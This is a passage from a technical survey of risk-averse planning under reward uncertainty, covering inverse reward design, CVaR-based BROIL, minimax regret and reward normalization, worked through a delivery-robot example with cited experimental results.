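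The method considers 64 reward functions, with weights of −2, −1, 0 or 1 for each of the three terrains. It then chooses one set of weights before deployment, so planning takes less computation than it would with many reward functions. If the uncertainty about a terrain's weight is above a threshold, the method uses the lowest possible weight. Otherwise, it uses the posterior mean. Ellis and colleagues ran it with two priors, one uniform and one that already ranked the terrains, and compared it with maximum entropy IRL, which produces a single best-fitting reward. Each entry below is an average over five runs.

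| Reward model | Place 1: time in mud, path length | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 21%, 336 | 0%, 436 | 0%, 455 |
| Bayesian, informed prior | 6%, 343 | 0%, 431 | 0%, 493 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 31%, 327 | 17%, 267 | 90%, 465 |

Avoiding mud added little to the route's length in the first location but made it more than 60% longer in the second. In the third, the robot with the uniform prior avoided the mud and still took a slightly shorter path than the baseline.

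These results are weaker evidence for the worst-case rule than they seem. The researchers set the threshold at 0.99, on a scale where 1 is complete uncertainty, and the uncertainty about mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one. Neither reached the threshold, so the robot used the posterior mean for mud in every run. It avoided mud because the four possible weights for mud average −0.5, while asphalt had a weight of 1. The baseline left mud at its starting value of 0, which ranked it above grass. So the study mostly shows the benefit of a pessimistic prior. With the threshold at 0.95, the robot with the uniform prior would have given both mud and grass the lowest weight, −2, although the demonstrations contained some evidence about grass and none about mud.

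### Later tests of caution about rewards

Other researchers have tried to produce caution without telling the robot what the hazards might be. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) represents uncertainty about the reward with an ensemble of neural networks and computes policies that are robust to it. The policies behaved cautiously in a series of tasks where the cautious action became less and less obvious, without any task-specific safety tuning. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) learns driving costs, and the uncertainty in those costs, from expert demonstrations and evaluates them in difficult off-road navigation. Changing the vehicle's risk tolerance changed how it drove, especially around slopes and tall grass.

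Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, compared the per-step worst case with a milder rule in 12-by-12 grid worlds. The robot also questioned a simulated designer, so its uncertainty shrank over time. One planner used the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards at each step. The other used the average reward minus 1 or 100 times the variance. A multiplier of 1 gave the best combination of low regret and low variance. With 100 samples or a multiplier of 100, the robot preferred to stay near its starting square, a failure Liampas calls "blindness to success". Even the best of these planners gave up a lot of reward while the robot was very unsure of the objective.

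In a small example from Bajgar and colleagues, cautious planning leads an agent to avoid a square whose reward it doesn't know. The agent knows the reward of every other square in the grid, and the unknown square lies on the fastest route to the goal. Its prior for that square has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and the only demonstration it sees is compatible with either crossing the square or avoiding it. When the agent plans with the mean, it values crossing at 8.0 and going around at 5.2, so it crosses. When it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7, so it goes around.

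The largest recent test of worst-case planning does without a posterior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy reward and a reference policy, meaning some existing way of behaving. They consider every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r on the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and train a new policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The worst reward has a formula, which turns the objective into

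r · (average proxy reward) − √(1 − r²) · (penalty for departing from the reference policy)

up to constants that do not affect the choice of policy. The reference policy plays the part of IRD's training environment. If it never takes some action in some state, the correlation puts no limit on the reward there, and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

Liu and colleagues tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering grid world and a language-model task. They compared it with an earlier method, ORPO, that also penalizes departures from the reference policy but relies on a single proxy. Their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's and were competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, since the policies were trained to maximize them. That measure also leaves out trajectories that went outside the region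 the reference policy covers, which the researchers counted separately. As a more independent check, they evaluated policies in the traffic and pandemic tasks on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlation levels. The worst-case policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels.

### When the unfamiliar thing is good

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the main objection to their own planner. A robot that avoids lava because it has never seen lava will also avoid a giant pot of gold if it has never seen one. The red tiles could just as well be a moving walkway. Even if the robot gave 90% probability to a walkway worth 1,000 points and 10% to the mosaic, it would wait under the worst-case rule.

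Bajgar and colleagues' grid worlds show how much a cautious criterion can undervalue good behaviour. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the best policy crossed many of the others, which were safe. Averaged over the worst 10% of the posterior, this policy scored −4.1, against 62.1 for the cautious planner. An agent with that posterior cannot tell that the better policy is safe, so some loss is unavoidable, but the gap is large.

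In an interview on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell accepted that, from the robot's point of view, unknown terrain could as easily be a magic carpet as lava. He defended caution on the grounds that people know surprises include catastrophes and dead ends, which the robot's prior omits. The paper used a bell-curve prior for convenience. A more accurate prior would give extra probability to very bad rewards, and risk aversion has a similar effect without requiring the designer to specify exactly how much. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that adding probability symmetrically to both extremes would not be enough, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that it had to be added to the low end.

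This makes the disagreement partly empirical. If unfamiliar things are much more often ruinous than wonderful, an expected-value planner with an accurate prior would avoid them too, and the worst-case rule is a crude substitute for that prior. The assumption is plausible for a car or a robot near lava, but much less so for Brown and colleagues' vacuuming robot on a new rug. A worst-case planner can't account for this difference except through the choice of which rewards to include.

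*Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) treats unfamiliar terrain and bad terrain as related but distinct. Its map stores predicted ground properties and uncertainty in separate layers before combining them into a score, so an operator can change the penalty for uncertainty without retraining the predictor. This is outcome uncertainty, about how the ground will affect the robot, but the same design would work for a reward posterior. An IRD robot could record "unknown" and "probably harmful" separately, and a robot vacuum could then penalize the unknown less than a self-driving car would.

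The planner can also take too much risk when no candidate reward is close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that represents terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. A linear reward on those values probably can't favour dirt over grass and also forbid lava, so even the worst reward in the sample may still allow the robot to drive into lava. Liu and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they limited the candidates to weighted sums of known features, to stop their planner from guarding against absurd rewards. The restricted planner had the best worst-case results when the feature list was right, but its performance declined when the evaluation included features missing during training. The unrestricted planner's performance declined very little.

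## Can an agent trade average performance against its worst cases?

The delivery robot waits under the worst-case rule, however improbable objective C is, but drives along the edge of the red tiles under the expected-value rule, although this does 10 points of damage under C. Two measures from finance, value at risk and conditional value at risk, allow for rules in between. Both are calculated from the bad end of the posterior and take account of how probable the bad objectives are.

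### Measuring the bad end of the posterior

The value at risk (VaR) of a plan at the 90% level is the highest value that the plan reaches or exceeds with a probability of at least 90%:

VaR(X) = max { x : P(X ≥ x) ≥ 0.9 }

Here X is the plan's value under an objective drawn from the posterior. Objectives A and B together have probability 0.9, so the VaR is 4 for the shortcut, 7 for the edge, 5 for the detour and 0 for waiting. The robot drives along the edge, and it would do so even if the damage under C were 10,000 points, because VaR doesn't depend on how bad the outcome is in the remaining 10% of the posterior. VaR can also change abruptly. If the probability of C rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the edge's VaR drops from 7 to −10, and the robot waits.

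Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average value over a chosen fraction of the posterior, starting with the objectives under which the plan does worst. For the worst 20%, that means all of C, which has probability 0.1, and another 0.1 from B:

- Shortcut: (0.1 × (−30) + 0.1 × 4) / 0.2 = −13
- Edge: (0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × 7) / 0.2 = −1.5
- Detour: (0.1 × (−2) + 0.1 × 5) / 0.2 = 1.5
- Wait: 0

So the robot takes the detour. For the worst 10%, only C counts, and the robot waits. More generally, it waits if the fraction is below 14%, takes the detour between 14% and about 47%, and drives along the edge above that. At 100%, CVaR equals the ordinary average.

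CVaR is often defined as the average of all values at or below the VaR. That works for a smooth distribution but not for a short list of candidates. The detour's VaR at the 80% level is 5, and the detour is worth 5 or less under all three objectives, so this definition would give its ordinary average, 4.3. Brown and colleagues instead use a formula that works for any distribution. With q as the chosen fraction,

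CVaR(X) = max over σ of ( σ − (1/q) · E[max(0, σ − X)] )

The formula takes a cutoff σ and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/q. For the detour, the best cutoff is 5. Only C falls below it, by 7 points, so the CVaR is 5 − 5 × 0.1 × 7 = 1.5.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give an equivalent definition of CVaR that shows more clearly what it protects against. An adversary can shift probability between objectives but cannot multiply any objective's probability by more than 1/q. A plan's CVaR is the lowest average the adversary can force. For the worst 20%, the limit is a factor of five, so the adversary raises C's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and gives the rest to B. The edge then averages 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 7 = −1.5, as before. A robot that plans for the worst 20% therefore guards against having underestimated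 an objective's probability by up to a factor of five.

CVaR also avoids a problem with the worst-case planner in inverse reward design, which becomes more cautious as it draws more samples. CVaR averages a fixed share of the samples, such as the worst 10%, which is one sample out of 10 or 100 out of 1,000. If a plan's value follows a bell curve, that average settles at about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, and further samples only make the estimate more precise.

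### Blending the average with the tail

Even in risky settings, planning only for the tail can produce absurd behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Brown and colleagues therefore proposed Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), which chooses the policy that maximizes

λ · (expected value) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

The user sets λ from 0 to 1. The agent follows the expected-value rule at λ = 1 and considers only the tail at λ = 0.

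With the worst 20% as the tail, the edge scores 5.9λ − 1.5(1 − λ) and the detour scores 4.3λ + 1.5(1 − λ). The scores are equal at λ ≈ 0.65, so the robot takes the detour below that value and the edge above it. With the worst 10% as the tail, the robot waits when λ is below 0.32, takes the detour between 0.32 and 0.83, and takes the edge above 0.83. The user therefore has to choose both λ and the size of the tail, and neither has an obvious correct value.

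A user can understand a choice of λ by working out the probabilities it implies. At λ = 0.5 with the worst 20%, the robot ranks the three moving plans as an expected-value planner would if A, B and C had probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The user can then consider whether C should count as three times as probable as it is under the posterior. One set of probabilities works for all three plans because C is the worst objective for each of them, followed by B. When different plans do badly under different objectives, each plan has its own adjusted probabilities, and no single averaged reward can replace the blend.

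BROIL finds the best policy with a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. Maximizing VaR, by contrast, is NP-hard. The program does not search over policies directly. Its main variables are the state-action frequencies u(s, a), the average number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value under a candidate reward Rᵢ is then a weighted sum, Rᵢ · u. If candidate i has probability pᵢ, the program is

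maximize λ Σᵢ pᵢ (Rᵢ · u) + (1 − λ) (σ − (1/q) Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ)

subject to

- zᵢ ≥ σ − Rᵢ · u and zᵢ ≥ 0, for every candidate i
- Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′), for every state s
- u(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action

The first term of the objective is the expected value, and the second is the CVaR formula. Each zᵢ measures how far the policy falls short of the cutoff σ under candidate i, and is zero if it doesn't fall short. (In the standard form that the paper's appendix gives, the shortfall term has the wrong sign, which would leave the program without a maximum.)

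The second constraint keeps the frequencies physically possible. The left side is the number of times the agent acts in state s. The right side adds the probability of starting there, p₀(s), to the arrivals from other states, which are reduced by the discount factor γ because they come a step later. Without this constraint, the program could assign every visit to the best square even if the agent never travelled there. Once the program has found the frequencies, dividing u(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of taking action a there.

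Brown and colleagues solved this program on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 squares in about two minutes on average. That time does not include inferring the posterior, which usually takes much longer.

### Why cautious policies randomize

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state, the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement is expensive, and its cost follows a bell curve. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very costly, and this chance grows as the machine ages. With no demonstrations to learn from, the agent planned with 2,000 rewards sampled from the prior and used the worst 1% as the tail.

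At λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts, because doing nothing costs less on average. At λ = 0, it always replaces them in the oldest state and does so with some probability in the second and third. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved CVaR with only a small loss of expected value. The tail contained only 20 of the 2,000 samples, so the exact policy at λ = 0 depends heavily on a few extreme draws.

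Randomizing helps when different actions do badly under different objectives. Suppose the lobby has one route over red tiles and another over blue tiles. The owner minds only one colour, and each is equally likely. A trip is worth 10 over the harmless colour and −10 over the other. Either route alone has a CVaR of −10 for the worst 20%. If the robot flips a coin each night, it averages 0 under both objectives, so its CVaR is 0. Randomizing gains nothing in the original table, because every plan that involves moving does worst under C.

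The coin flip still leaves the owner at risk on any particular night. BROIL averages over chance, including the robot's own coin flips, before it evaluates the worst cases. Randomizing therefore replaces a 50% chance of doing harm on every trip with the near certainty of doing harm on about half of them. This is an improvement if the harm from each trip adds up. But suppose a single crossing ruins the owner's tiles. A robot that keeps to one route then has a 50% chance of never ruining them, while one that flips a coin each night has a 99% chance of ruining them within a week. To account for this, the planner's model has to record whether the tiles are already broken.

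Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, studied when a random decision can reduce risk. They showed that if the probabilities are known, randomizing cannot help under any risk measure for which picking between two decisions at random is never less risky than the safer of the two. CVaR has this property when the coin flip counts as part of the risk. On a single night, the robot with the coin still has a 50% chance of scoring −10, so its CVaR is −10, the same as for either fixed route. But if the probabilities are themselves uncertain, then for any risk measure that is averse to this uncertainty and meets a mild continuity condition, there is some problem in which a random decision does strictly better than every fixed one.

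### When caution still takes the shortcut

In their other main experiment, Brown and colleagues used a small grid of red and white squares whose rewards were unknown. The agent saw one demonstration, which stayed on white squares and left through the exit in the bottom right corner. From this, the agent could infer that red was probably worse than white, but not how much worse. The demonstration also didn't cover the top right of the grid, where the fastest way out crosses red squares. The agent drew 2,000 reward functions from its posterior and used the worst 5% as the tail.

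The policy optimized for mean reward cut through the red squares. The policy optimized only for CVaR also took a shortcut, through the red square on the far right. In some of the sampled rewards, white squares carry a penalty too, and the penalty for red is only slightly larger, so a long route over white is also risky. The agent avoided red only when Brown and colleagues measured each reward relative to the demonstrator's performance and gave the tail enough weight. A plan with a high CVaR has a tolerable total reward under the bad objectives, but it may still go through unfamiliar territory.

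They also compared BROIL with two older methods. The first, a worst-case method, penalizes the largest deviation from the demonstrator's feature totals, whether or not the demonstration makes that penalty plausible. It avoided red squares, but trying to match those totals exactly made it act so randomly that it didn't always reach the exit quickly. The second, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, sometimes crossed red squares and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL scored better than both on expected value and CVaR. However, the experiment had no true reward, and the researchers scored every policy on the posterior that BROIL was built to optimize, which favours BROIL.

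### Larger problems and learned policies

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, which rules out most robots. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* removes both requirements. Its method, PG-BROIL, trains a neural network policy by trial and error in four repeated steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
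2. Score the same trajectories under every candidate reward.
3. Find the cutoff σ that separates the tail from the other candidates.
4. Adjust the policy to do better, giving extra weight to the candidates in the tail.

If the average and the worst 5% of cases get equal weight (λ = 0.5), a candidate reward in that worst 5% counts 21 times as much as an equally probable one outside it. Scoring under many candidate rewards takes more computation but no extra trials, which are usually the main constraint.

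In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal beyond a gray region. Being in the region was worth −500 with probability 0.05, −40 with probability 0.05, 0 with probability 0.2, 40 with probability 0.3 and 50 with probability 0.4. The average is +5, so the expected-value rule favours going through. At high values of λ the robot drove straight across, at 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and at low values it took a longer path almost entirely around it. But the policy trained at λ = 0 had worse expected return and worse CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2. The researchers attribute this instability to CVaR's sharp cutoff, which makes a candidate's weight jump when it enters or leaves the tail. Entropic risk, a smooth alternative to CVaR, gave similar results.

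They then inferred posteriors from a few preferences between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot that should collect trash and stay out of a gray border learned from three comparisons. In the arm task, a two-jointed arm that should reach a target learned from five comparisons. None of the five showed the arm entering a region of unknown value, but in the test that region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

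| Average per episode | PG-BROIL | Mean reward | Best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: trash collected | 8.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| TrashBot: steps in gray border | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Arm: steps at target | 102.0 | 94.5 | 16.8 |
| Arm: steps in unknown region | 1.7 | 13.5 | 28.4 |

In the TrashBot experiment, a cautious robot surprisingly collected five times as much trash as one that planned for the average reward. The preferred demonstrations had spent a lot of time in the white area where the trash lay, so the mean reward gave being in that area about as much weight as picking up trash. A robot following the mean reward could score well by staying there. But many candidate rewards gave the white area a negative weight, so the cautious robot, which used PG-BROIL, couldn't rely on this coincidence in the data and had to collect trash.

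These numbers probably overstate the advantage. The TrashBot results are for the best λ the researchers tried, 0.8, but a user who doesn't know the true reward can't tell which λ is best. In another run in the appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the gray border, more than either alternative in the table. According to the appendix, the posterior was also reduced to 20 samples. If PG-BROIL trained on those, the worst 5% was a single sample, so the tail term was equivalent to the worst-case rule. In the arm task, time at the target varied so much between episodes that the lead over the mean reward may be due to chance.

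The largest gap was in the Atari game Boxing, where a player's score is hits landed minus hits taken. PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and none of the five comparison methods scored above 1.7. The mean reward gave credit for landing hits but did not account for the risk of being hit, so an agent trained on it stayed close to the opponent. This result also used the best λ (0.3) and came from three training runs.

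*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) later proved that its policy gradient method for this kind of training converges. The method accounts for both randomness in outcomes and uncertainty about the environment. Its error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training steps and of the number of samples per step, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many of both. As the agent learns more about the environment, its cautious policy also approaches the best policy for the true environment.

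### Caution and calibration

TrashBot suggests that caution can help when the posterior's average is misleading. Bajgar and colleagues' comparison in their 100 random grid worlds is more controlled, because they planned with three posteriors of different quality. These came from ValueWalk, a slow but nearly exact sampler; QVIRL, their own faster approximation; and AVRIL, the overconfident method from 2021. For each posterior, one policy maximized the mean and another maximized CVaR over the worst 10%.

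The first column of results uses the true reward. The other two use ValueWalk's posterior, even for policies planned with a different posterior. Under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. Scores in the second column can exceed 100 because some candidate rewards give higher returns than the true one.

| Policy | True return | Posterior average | Posterior worst 10% |
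|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly optimal policy | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Bajgar and colleagues write that optimizing CVaR improved the worst cases but lowered the mean return for all methods. Their table shows this for ValueWalk and QVIRL, but AVRIL's mean return rose from 5.4 to 27.1. Its true return rose even more, from worse than random to 36.7.

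Caution may be most useful when the posterior is bad, although this is an inference from these numbers and the experiment was not designed to test it. A planner that maximizes the mean heads for squares with high estimated rewards, and when the posterior is poor, many of those estimates are too high. CVaR gives a lower value to squares whose rewards are uncertain, which removes some of the overestimates. A nearly exact posterior has fewer of these errors, and caution made almost no difference to the true return there. With QVIRL, whose intervals were well calibrated, caution may have lowered the return by a few points.

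A better posterior also helped more than caution did. Switching from the mean to CVaR raised AVRIL's true return by 59 points, while replacing its posterior with ValueWalk's raised it by 98. But three posteriors are too few to establish a pattern. AVRIL's estimates were also both off-centre and too narrow, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two faults. The truly optimal policy's −4.1 in the bottom row shows that a good CVaR score isn't the same as good performance.

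Caution can also fail because of the overconfidence it is supposed to guard against. When the delivery robot plans for the worst 20%, it takes the detour only if its posterior gives C a probability above 4%. If the posterior gives C 1% instead of 10%, the robot drives along the edge. If the probability is zero, CVaR offers no more protection than any other rule.

Löhr and colleagues demonstrated this failure with a simulated car, although their example concerns uncertainty about outcomes rather than about the objective. A short route through three hazardous squares is better on average than a safe detour, but the car crashes on about 27% of drives along it. The car plans from a fixed set of past observations, few of which come from the hazardous squares. When those few included no crash, a planner that maximized CVaR estimated the probability of a crash as zero and took the short route.

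Their solution is to plan with a credal set, which contains every probability that is plausible given the data, and to apply the risk measure to the least favourable one. Ten safe crossings, for example, are compatible with a 10% chance of crashing each time, since a run of ten would then occur 35% of the time. The car that planned this way never crashed, however few observations it had. At first it avoided the hazard because it had too few observations to rule out a high risk, and later because its observations showed that the risk was high. A delivery robot could treat the probability of C in the same way, but it has no record of past crossings to calculate a plausible range from, so its designer would have to choose one.

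## How should plans be compared when objectives use different zero points and scales?

In the table of red tiles, the shortcut is worth 10 under objective A and −30 under objective C. Comparing these numbers makes sense only if both objectives use the same scale and zero point, and human input rarely establishes either.

In the choice formula from Jeon and colleagues, adding a constant to the value of every option multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor. The choice probabilities stay the same, so no comparison or demonstration can reveal the zero point. This holds only if the constant is added to the value of whole trajectories, because adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best behaviour when some routes take more steps than others. The scale is nearly as hard to find. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the formula as doubling β, so the agent can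 infer the scale only if it already knows how reliable the person is. If the person never errs, their behaviour is the same at every scale, as Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation*.

### How the robot's choice changes

Suppose someone adds 20 to every value under C. The shortcut is now worth −10 under C, the edge 10, the detour 18 and waiting 20. The order of the plans under C and the gaps between them stay the same. But the lowest value in the edge's row is now 7, and the lowest value in the row for waiting is still 0. A robot that follows the worst-case rule therefore switches from waiting to driving along the edge of what may be a fragile mosaic.

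Now suppose someone instead multiplies the original values under C by 0.1. C still ranks the plans in the same order, but the shortcut's expected value rises to 6.9 and the edge's to 6.8, so the expected-value rule switches from the edge to the shortcut.

| Rule | Original table | 20 added to C | C multiplied by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Expected value | Edge | Edge | Shortcut |
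| Worst case | Wait | Edge | Wait |
| CVaR, worst 20% | Detour | Edge | Edge |
| Minimax regret | Detour | Detour | Edge |

The most-likely rule picks the same plan after a shift or a change of scale because it never compares one objective with another. The expected-value rule and minimax regret also pick the same plan after a shift, but a change of scale can alter their choices. Under the expected-value rule, the shift raises every plan's average by the same 2 points. Under minimax regret, the constant cancels when the agent subtracts a plan's value from the best plan's value.

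### Reference points in inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the zero-point problem when they built their worst-case planner. They describe a choice between two actions with features φ₁ and φ₂. Subtracting φ₂ from both gives the second action a value of 0 under every candidate reward, so the worst-case rule picks it unless the first action scores higher under every candidate. Subtracting φ₁ instead would favour the first action in the same way. A feature's zero point is usually an arbitrary result of how someone encoded it, so the encoding would determine what the robot does.

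Changing the zero point also changes the robot's choice in the red-tile example. No plan in the table beats another under all three objectives. If the designer measures every value relative to the shortcut, the shortcut scores 0 under every objective, every other plan scores below 0 under at least one, and the "cautious" robot takes the shortcut. The robot waits in the original table only because the example measures values relative to waiting.

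The designer therefore has to choose a reference value cᵢ for each sampled reward, and the planner becomes

ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ (wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The starting state.** Its value is 0 under every sampled reward. When the samples disagree strongly, the robot tends to stay where it is.
- **Training feature counts.** Here cᵢ = wᵢ · φ̃, the value of what the robot would have done in the training environment under the proxy reward. When in doubt, the robot tries to reproduce the mix of features it would have met there.
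- **Other trajectories.** Here cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) dξ, which summarises how much reward the environment offers under wᵢ. A trajectory scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every sample.

The logarithm in the last option acts as a soft maximum. For the four plans in the lobby, it is 10.1 under A, 7.2 under B and 0.1 under C, close to the best values of 10, 7 and 0. After subtracting these, the detour's worst score is −5.1, compared with −10.1 for both the edge and waiting, and −30.1 for the shortcut. So the robot takes the detour, as it does under minimax regret, which subtracts the best values themselves.

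Training feature counts did best in the preliminary comparison that favoured the per-step planner. The researchers think this is because the test maps resembled the training map closely enough that, despite the lava, the robot could usually find a route much like one available in training. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. For example, a robot in a building with no familiar flooring could not match its training features, so staying put might be the better default.

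### Regret against the demonstrator

When the human input is a demonstration, the demonstrator's own performance is an obvious reference point. Brown and colleagues built this into a second version of BROIL. It replaces a policy's value under each candidate reward with

(value of the policy) − (value of the demonstrator's behaviour)

and estimates the second term from the average feature totals of the demonstrations. The subtraction lowers every policy's expected value by the same amount, so it matters only for the CVaR term.

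Its effect on that term explains why the agent in the red-and-white grid took a shortcut through red under plain CVaR but avoided red under the regret version. Suppose a long route crosses six white squares and a short one crosses two white squares and one red. Under one candidate reward, each white square gives −5 and each red square −6, so the long route totals −30 and the short one −16. Under another, white gives −1 and red −10, so the totals are −6 and −12. The short route has the better worst-case total, −16 against −30.

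Now suppose the demonstrator crossed five white squares, for totals of −25 and −5. Relative to the demonstrator, the long route scores −5 and −1, and the short one scores +9 and −7. The long route now has the better worst case. A reward that penalises white heavily also gives the demonstration a low score, so it no longer counts strongly against a route over white. The tail now contains mostly rewards under which red is much worse than white, because the demonstrator never touched red.

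Using the demonstrator as the reference makes sense if the demonstrator is good. Using a careless one gives the planner less reason to avoid the same carelessness. If the delivery robot kept the same posterior but its reference was someone who drove along the edge, planning for the worst 20% would send it along the edge instead of on the detour.

### Regret against the best plan

Minimax regret doesn't need a demonstrator. It compares each plan with the best one available for each objective. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define it as a game. The agent picks a policy f. An adversary sees it, then picks a reward r from the feasible set R and a rival policy g, to make the agent's loss as large as possible. The agent's problem is

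min over f of max over r, g of (r · g − r · f)

Here f and g are lists of state-action frequencies, as in BROIL's linear program. The set R can come from limits a user gives or from constraints that observed behaviour implies. No probabilities are attached to its members.

In the lobby, the largest regrets are 30 for the shortcut (under C), 10 for the edge, 5 for the detour and 10 for waiting (under A). The robot takes the detour because its largest regret is the smallest. It can do slightly better by choosing at random each night, taking the edge with probability 3/11 and the detour with probability 8/11. Its average regret is then about 4.2 under both A and C, and lower under B, so whichever objective is correct, no plan beats this mixture by more than about 4.2 points on average. As with BROIL's coin flips, some nights can be worse than the average. Under C, the robot still falls 10 points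 short whenever it takes the edge.

Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret to the worst-case rule because it penalises a policy under a given reward only if another policy would have done better under that same reward. Waiting now incurs a penalty. Like the worst-case rule, however, minimax regret does not account for how probable C is.

Minimizing maximum regret can also lead the robot to switch plans when someone adds an option that it will never choose. Suppose the robot could race across the tiles at full speed, for 20 points under A, 0 under B and −100 under C. Racing has a maximum regret of 100, so the robot rejects it. But its 20 points raise every other plan's regret under A by 10, which brings the detour's maximum regret up to 15 and the edge's to 12. The robot now drives along the edge instead of taking the detour. Regret against a fixed demonstrator doesn't have this problem.

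### Computing minimax regret

The adversary has infinitely many rewards to choose from, so Regan and Boutilier generate them as needed:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the rewards and rival policies collected so far.
2. Find the reward and rival policy that cause this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is no higher than the value from step 1, stop. Otherwise, add the pair to the collection and repeat.

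For the red tiles, the collection starts with only A. Step 1 picks the shortcut, which has no regret under A. Step 2 finds C, under which the shortcut has a regret of 30. With A and C in the collection, step 1 picks the 3-to-8 mixture, with a regret of 4.2. No objective gives the mixture a higher regret, so the search ends without adding B.

Step 1 is an ordinary linear program. Step 2 is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, so exact solutions were practical only for small problems. Allowing those variables to take fractional values made the method much faster. In randomly generated problems, the resulting minimax regret was off by well under 10% on average, and a resource-allocation problem with 90 states and 10 actions took less than three seconds. But the approximation can miss the adversary's best reply, so it gives a lower bound on the true minimax regret,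 which could be higher.

Much of this difficulty is unavoidable because the problem is NP-hard, as Oh and Kim (2012) note in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*. Their method first lists every policy that is optimal for at least one feasible reward, since the adversary never needs to use any other policy for comparison. It divides the set of rewards into regions, one for each such policy, and finds new policies by moving from a region to its neighbours. This was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method, but the running time grows in proportion to the number of these policies, which can be enormous.

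Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, compute regret by adding up how far each chosen action falls short of the best action at that step, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. This gives exact minimax regret when the uncertainty at each state and action is independent of the rest. An owner's dislike of red tiles violates this independence because it applies to every red tile at once. Treating the tiles as independent overstates regret because it lets the adversary switch objectives mid-route. The per-step planner in inverse reward design can similarly combine mutually exclusive penalties. For dependent uncertainty, Rigter et al. let the adversary switch only every n steps. A larger n represents the dependence better but takes more computation.

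### Putting objectives on a common scale

None of these reference points determines the scale. The most direct work on that problem comes from research on moral uncertainty, which is about how to act when unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory corresponds to a candidate objective, and the credence in that theory corresponds to the objective's posterior probability.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, studied this question in learning agents, using grid-world versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Their utilitarian theory counts the people harmed, so diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing −X. Their deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes, so diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing 0. With X = 5 and equal credences, diverting has an expected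 value of −1 and doing nothing −2.5, so the agent diverts. If the deontological −1 becomes −10, diverting falls to −5.5 and the agent does nothing. Both versions of the deontological theory rank the two actions the same way, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between −1 and −10.

One response is to rescale the objectives so that they have equal spread by some measure. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares six such measures. The last column below gives the number by which each method would divide the values under A, B and C in the lobby.

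| Normalization | What it assumes is equal for every objective | Divisors for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Gap between the best and worst options | 10, 7, 30 |
| Max-mean | Gap between the best option and the average | 4.3, 3, 10.5 |
| Mean-min | Gap between the average and the worst option | 5.8, 4, 19.5 |
| Variance | Variance across options (the divisor is its square root) | 3.8, 2.5, 11.9 |
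| Deviation from the median | Average distance from the median option | 3.3, 2, 9.5 |
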